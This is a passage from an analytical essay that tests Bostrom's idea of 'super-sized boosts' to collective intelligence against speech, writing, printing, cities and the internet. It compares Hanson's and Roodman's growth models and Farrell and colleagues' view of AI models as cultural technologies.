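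### What tool, book and city counts leave out

None of these quantities measures how well a group solves problems. A toolkit with more parts can work less well. Vaesen and colleagues give the example of Inuit harpoons, which had floats to stop a wounded seal from diving. Adding floats makes a harpoon more complex, but after a certain point they only make it harder to use. Tool counts also leave out the songs, stories and rituals that Tasmanians had to learn, some of which were surely more complex than a bone point. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that no existing dataset adequately tests whether technologies become more complex over time.

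Book counts give a thousand copies of an almanac a thousand times the weight of the only copy of a new proof. City growth is an even less direct measure of problem-solving. A city may grow because printers attract merchants, students and paper-makers from elsewhere, so its gain is partly another city's loss. An astronomical table printed in one city could also help sailors from every port in Europe, and a comparison between cities would miss most of that benefit. Dittmar noted that economists had found no sign of an effect of printing in measures of national income or productivity.

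A better historical measure would follow one problem whose answer stays the same. The length of the year is a rare example. The Julian calendar, which Rome adopted in 46–45 BC, makes the year about 11 minutes too long. The Gregorian calendar of 1582 cut the error to less than half a minute, making it about 25 times as accurate. One could place Maya or Chinese astronomy on the same scale. But the accuracy of an official calendar depends on what rulers will adopt as well as on what astronomers know. European scholars had known for centuries before 1582 that the Julian year was too long.

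## How speech, writing and printing would be classified

Researchers have no set of problems, such as working out the length of the year, on which they could compare people's performance before and after the invention of writing. They therefore have to classify speech, writing and printing by applying a definition to patchy evidence. Bostrom defines collective superintelligence relative to humanity in the early twenty-first century. He thinks humanity already comes close to it by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, because the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since then.

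He adds that some inventions may have given humanity "super-sized boosts". He is most confident about spoken language and qualifies cities, writing and printing with "perhaps". A boost is super-sized if another innovation of comparable impact would produce a collective superintelligence today. Which inventions qualify depends on what makes two impacts comparable, which he doesn't explain.

### What "comparable impact" could mean

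Comparable impact could mean the same proportional gain, the same absolute gain, or the same range of newly solvable problems. These can rank two inventions in opposite orders, as some invented figures show:

| | Writing | Printing |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per year, before and after | 10, then 100 | 1,000, then 3,000 |
| Proportional gain | 10 times | 3 times |
| Absolute gain | 90 | 2,000 |
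| Newly solvable kinds of problem | 8 | 1 |

Writing is the bigger boost by proportion and by range, while printing is far bigger in absolute terms. Suppose the world now solves 100,000 such problems a year. An innovation with the same proportional effect as writing would raise that to a million. One with the same absolute effect would raise it to 100,090, an unnoticeable increase. One with the same effect on range would let people solve eight kinds of problem that nobody can solve today, which could matter a great deal even if the yearly total hardly changed.

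Bostrom can't have meant absolute gains. He estimates that in early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to become productive enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today the world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. In absolute terms, ninety minutes of growth today would therefore count as much as a million years of growth in early prehistory. He also denies that a 50% increase in population would be enough, although it would add more people than were alive in 1965.

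The proportional reading fits Bostrom's population figures best, but it requires a ratio scale, which exists for particular tasks and not for intelligence as a whole. Counting newly solvable problems avoids that requirement, but the count depends on how problems are divided, since predicting eclipses could be one kind of problem or twenty. Still, Bostrom seems to have the range of solvable problems in mind when he discusses language as a mental ability. He says that people would become superintelligent if they gained new mental modules as advantageous as the ones behind complex language.

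### A test with explicit conditions

Bostrom's examples give a rough idea of how large a gain has to be. A 50% rise in population is too little, a thousandfold rise comes close, and MegaEarth's millionfold rise is enough. One can therefore express an invention's effect as the number of extra people it is worth, without any unit of intelligence. On this approach, an invention gives a super-sized boost if it meets four conditions:

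- A society with the invention outperforms a society a thousand times as populous without it.
- It does so in at least four of six domains: food, engineering, government, trade, medicine and the mathematical sciences.
- The society without the invention has everything else that people had just before it.
- All of this happens within a century of the invention.

Other numbers or domains would also be reasonable. The thousandfold threshold is lenient, because Bostrom says only that such a gain approaches superintelligence. The one-century limit is strict, but a longer one would credit each invention with gains from later inventions.

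Record keeping illustrates the first condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a palace has to keep track of 100,000 debts and a trained person can reliably remember 50. Without writing, the palace needs 2,000 people. If two scribes with clay tablets can do the same job, writing is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in staff. The test also requires breadth because writing gives almost no help with other tasks, such as setting a broken leg.

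The verdicts below are judgements, with the confidence they seem to deserve in brackets. The last column drops the time limit.

| Invention | Size and breadth of the gain | Passes within a century? | Passes eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Vast in all six domains | Probably not (low) | Yes (high) |
| Cities | Moderate in most domains | No (moderate) | Probably not (low) |
| Writing | Vast for records and long arguments, small elsewhere at first | No (high) | Probably (moderate) |
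| Printing | Vast in copies, much smaller in problems solved | No (high) | Unclear (low) |
| The internet | Large for finding and sharing information | Not so far (moderate) | Too early to say |

### The reasons for each verdict

People without language, however many, could not agree where to meet next month or warn each other about a valley that only one of them had seen. The gain from speech is therefore easily large and broad enough to qualify, but its timing makes it hard to classify. Estimates of when language arose differ by hundreds of thousands of years. If it developed gradually, each generation spoke only slightly better than its parents, so no society gained much over the one just before it, even though the total gain was vast.

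There is also no society without language to compare with those that have it. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after schools brought them together around 1980, but the people around them already had a language and everything it had made possible. Chimpanzees have no such language, but they also have different brains. Bostrom attributes people's ability to communicate complex thoughts to relatively minor changes in the size and organisation of the brain. Some of the apparent effects of speech may therefore count as quality superintelligence rather than collective superintelligence. Writing is easier to classify because people's brains were the same before and after it.

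Scaling exponents give an estimate for cities. With a high-end exponent of 1.15, a thousand equal villages that merged into one city would produce 1,000^0.15, or about 2.8, times as much per head, which is far below a thousandfold. But the exponents come from modern places that already trade and communicate. The first cities may have gained more, since only a large settlement could support full-time metalworkers, priests and officials.

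Most of the earliest written tablets from Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, are accounts, and centuries passed before scribes wrote down much literature or law. In its first hundred years, writing probably changed government and trade but did little for food or medicine. It would rate much higher over the long run, because mathematics, astronomy and eventually medicine came to depend on texts that strangers could check.

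Writing could have an even larger effect in Henrich's disputed model of how people copy skills. In that model, halving the average loss in copying has the same effect as squaring the population, so a society of a million people could keep skills that would otherwise need a trillion people. That is a millionfold gain, like MegaEarth's. But it depends on writing halving the loss, which it may not do for the many skills people learn by watching and practising.

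The baseline for printing is a society that already had writing, libraries and universities. Printing greatly increased the number of books, but a society with a thousand times as many books does not solve a thousand times as many problems. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) treats writing and printing as two successive cognitive revolutions, each of which raises accessible knowledge by some percentage. In its formula, output rises with knowledge raised to a power β below 1, so a huge increase in copies could produce only a modest increase in ability. If β were one third, a hundredfold increase in knowledge would multiply output by about 4.6, and a thousandfold increase in output would need a billion times as much knowledge. The paper doesn't estimate β or either percentage, so the formula can't classify printing.

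In a 2014 endnote, Bostrom thought that the internet had not yet amounted to a super-sized boost but might eventually do so, since the earlier inventions took centuries or millennia to show their full potential. That is a fair defence of the internet, but it weakens the original definition. If a boost can take two thousand years, an innovation as important as writing could appear tomorrow without producing a collective superintelligence in the lifetime of anyone now alive or their great-grandchildren.

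### Slow spread and shared credit

Literacy spread so slowly that even a vast effect would have been hard to notice. Suppose reading makes a person ten times as productive at solving problems. Average productivity rises by 45% when 5% of people can read, and reaches 9.1 times the original level when 90% can. If that takes 2,000 years, the gain is only about 12% per century, and each generation lives in a society much like that of the generation before. The example understates the early gain, because people who can't read still benefit from those who can, but that benefit is too small to turn a 12% gain into a thousandfold one.

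The other difficulty is that the inventions came in clusters. In Mesopotamia, cities, writing and organised states all appeared within several centuries of each other. Suppose that cities alone would double what a society can do, writing alone would also double it, and the two together would multiply it by 20. Comparing each invention with the society just before it favours whichever came later, because the first gets credit for a doubling and the second for a factor of ten. Any rule for sharing the credit equally would be arbitrary.

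Bostrom allows for this by saying that the inventions gave their boosts "individually or in combination". Three inventions that each multiplied ability tenfold would pass a thousandfold test together, though each would fail it alone. This may well describe cities, writing and printing, but it makes the claim much less informative about a single new technology, since even an innovation as important as printing would be only one ingredient of a superintelligence.

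### Growth modes as a rival test

Another approach is to look for dates when the whole human economy began to grow faster, instead of using lists of inventions. The economist Robin Hanson did this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), using estimates of world output over two million years. Most of his data come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who inferred early output from population because most people lived near subsistence until recently.

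Hanson's preferred model has three growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. The last column gives the time ten doublings (about thousandfold growth) take in each mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 2.2 million years |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 9,090 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 63 years |

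Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. To join an old mode of size *x* to a new one of size *y*, Hanson uses

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With *a* equal to 1, the two economies add up. A larger *a* makes the switch between them sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it gradual. The estimated *a* is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which took land and labour from hunting, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which helped farming as well as replacing some of it. Because the switch to industry is so gradual, 2020 falls in the middle of it in the model, and the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

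Neither writing nor printing begins a new growth mode. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia around 3300 BC, some 1,500 years after farming became dominant, and growth continued at the farming rate. Printing can't literally have started industrial growth either. If one printer's income had begun doubling every 6.3 years in 1450, it would have become larger than the whole world economy before 1700.

But the test is too coarse to show that writing had little effect. Hanson has 54 data points for two million years, and his earlier, almost equally accurate model misses swings that last 500 to 1,500 years. A one-off doubling of output from writing would equal about 909 years of ordinary farming growth, so it could easily be lost among those swings. The data are even sparser for speech, with only two estimates from before 10,000 BC, one for about two million years ago and one that Hanson assigns to 750,000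 BC. The model could not detect any effect that language had on population between estimates.

A new growth mode is also different from a super-sized boost. An invention could make a society a hundred times better at solving problems without changing its later growth rate, or it could raise the growth rate but make almost no difference for a century. A steady growth rate may also depend on inventions. Farming societies might have stopped growing without written records, in which case writing was essential to a mode that began before it. In Hanson's interpretation, only a handful of changes are fundamental, and the rest were either mostly irrelevant or largely bound to happen at about the time and scale they did, though an invention that was largely bound to happen could still have been enormously useful.

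Hanson's best candidate for what drives the industrial mode, which he suggests only weakly, is specialists exchanging knowledge within their subjects, instead of people passing seeds and tools to their neighbours. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750 and about every 15 years after that, while world output in 1750 took roughly a century to double. Because those journals were printed, printing may have been a precondition for the faster growth, two or three centuries before that growth showed up in world output.

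The number of modes also depends on the formula. When Hanson added exponentials, he needed four terms, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that became dominant in 1730. This version fit the data almost as well as the three-mode model, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. He found the extra term hard to interpret and thought it mainly served to slow the transition to industry.

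Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, needs no separate modes at all. In the basic version of his model, without random shocks,

growth rate = s × y^B

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. He estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. On a suitable graph, he observes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". If this is right, asking whether writing started a new mode has little point, because farming didn't start one either. Any invention that raised output would have speeded up later growth. But the model's median forecast is that output becomes infinite in 2047, which Roodman accepts is physically impossible. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had published a statistical model of this history, concedes that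 the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to be clearly better than verbal argument.

Bostrom cites Hanson's figures but places little weight on them. Another jump of the same size would make the world economy double about every two weeks, so it would grow a thousandfold in twenty weeks. That would easily satisfy the century limit. Bostrom notes that people persuaded by such curves may find it hard to imagine growth that fast without minds much faster and more efficient than ours, but he says the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rely on the curves. The historical curve also gives no reason to expect the next jump to come from a medium of communication, since none of the earlier jumps clearly did.

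### New social units and new media

Evans and colleagues would classify the inventions by the kind of thing they created, without asking for a measured gain. In their view, earlier "intelligence explosions" created new social units of thinking rather than improving individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence.

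By this standard, speech and writing clearly qualify, even if their effects took millennia. Evans and colleagues do not mention printing. One could argue that it only made existing texts cheaper, or that it created a new unit, the international scientific community, whose members read the same journals and corrected each other's mistakes. Without a rule for counting units, either answer is defensible. The approach also does not measure size, so a village council and a world government could each count as new. If Bostrom is right that language depended on changes in the brain, the contrast with brains is overstated for language.

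DeLong goes further in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, describing people as they are now as a "superintelligent anthology intelligence", by which he means that knowledge accumulates across many brains and generations. This is reasonable if the baseline is one person without inherited knowledge. But humanity as it is doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which requires vastly outperforming every system of the early twenty-first century, including humanity as a whole.

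Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Writing and print give people access to what others have written. Markets and bureaucracies also reorganise information by compressing it. A buyer of copper needs to know only its price, which summarises the circumstances of thousands of mines and factories. Farrell and colleagues argue that AI models do both, because they summarise an enormous body of human writing and let people transform it, for instance by turning a complicated report into plain language. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, uses a narrower criterion, by which a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. This includes writing, printing and sound recording but excludes steam engines.

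An invention can belong to this class without being a super-sized boost. Farrell and colleagues give Wikipedia as an example of a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited, and they say that nobody yet knows whether AI models will matter as much as print, markets or bureaucracies did. They also treat speed differently from Bostrom. One example they give of print's effects is its role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, more than three centuries after Gutenberg, and they credit eighteenth-century advances in printing as well as his press. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* claims that the Singularity, the supposed moment when technological change becomes explosive, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's model also includes a transition to industry, but in his figures the earlier jump to farming was larger and sharper.

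Their claim that large models are not intelligent agents and won't become so by getting bigger is more doubtful. In March 2025, they judged AI systems to be very far from matching people's ability to act in a changing world and revise their beliefs about it. Since then, agents have learned to complete software tasks that take professionals many hours, trying things and correcting their mistakes. Although these agents learned from what others have written, they do more than look it up.

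A system that is both a medium and an agent may need a separate classification for each role. An AI system that was only as good as a typical professional would not be a superintelligence by any definition that compares it with the best people. But if everyone on Earth could consult it at any time, it might improve humanity's collective problem-solving more than printing did. A far more capable system that its owner used only to trade shares might be a superintelligence without making anyone else better at solving problems.
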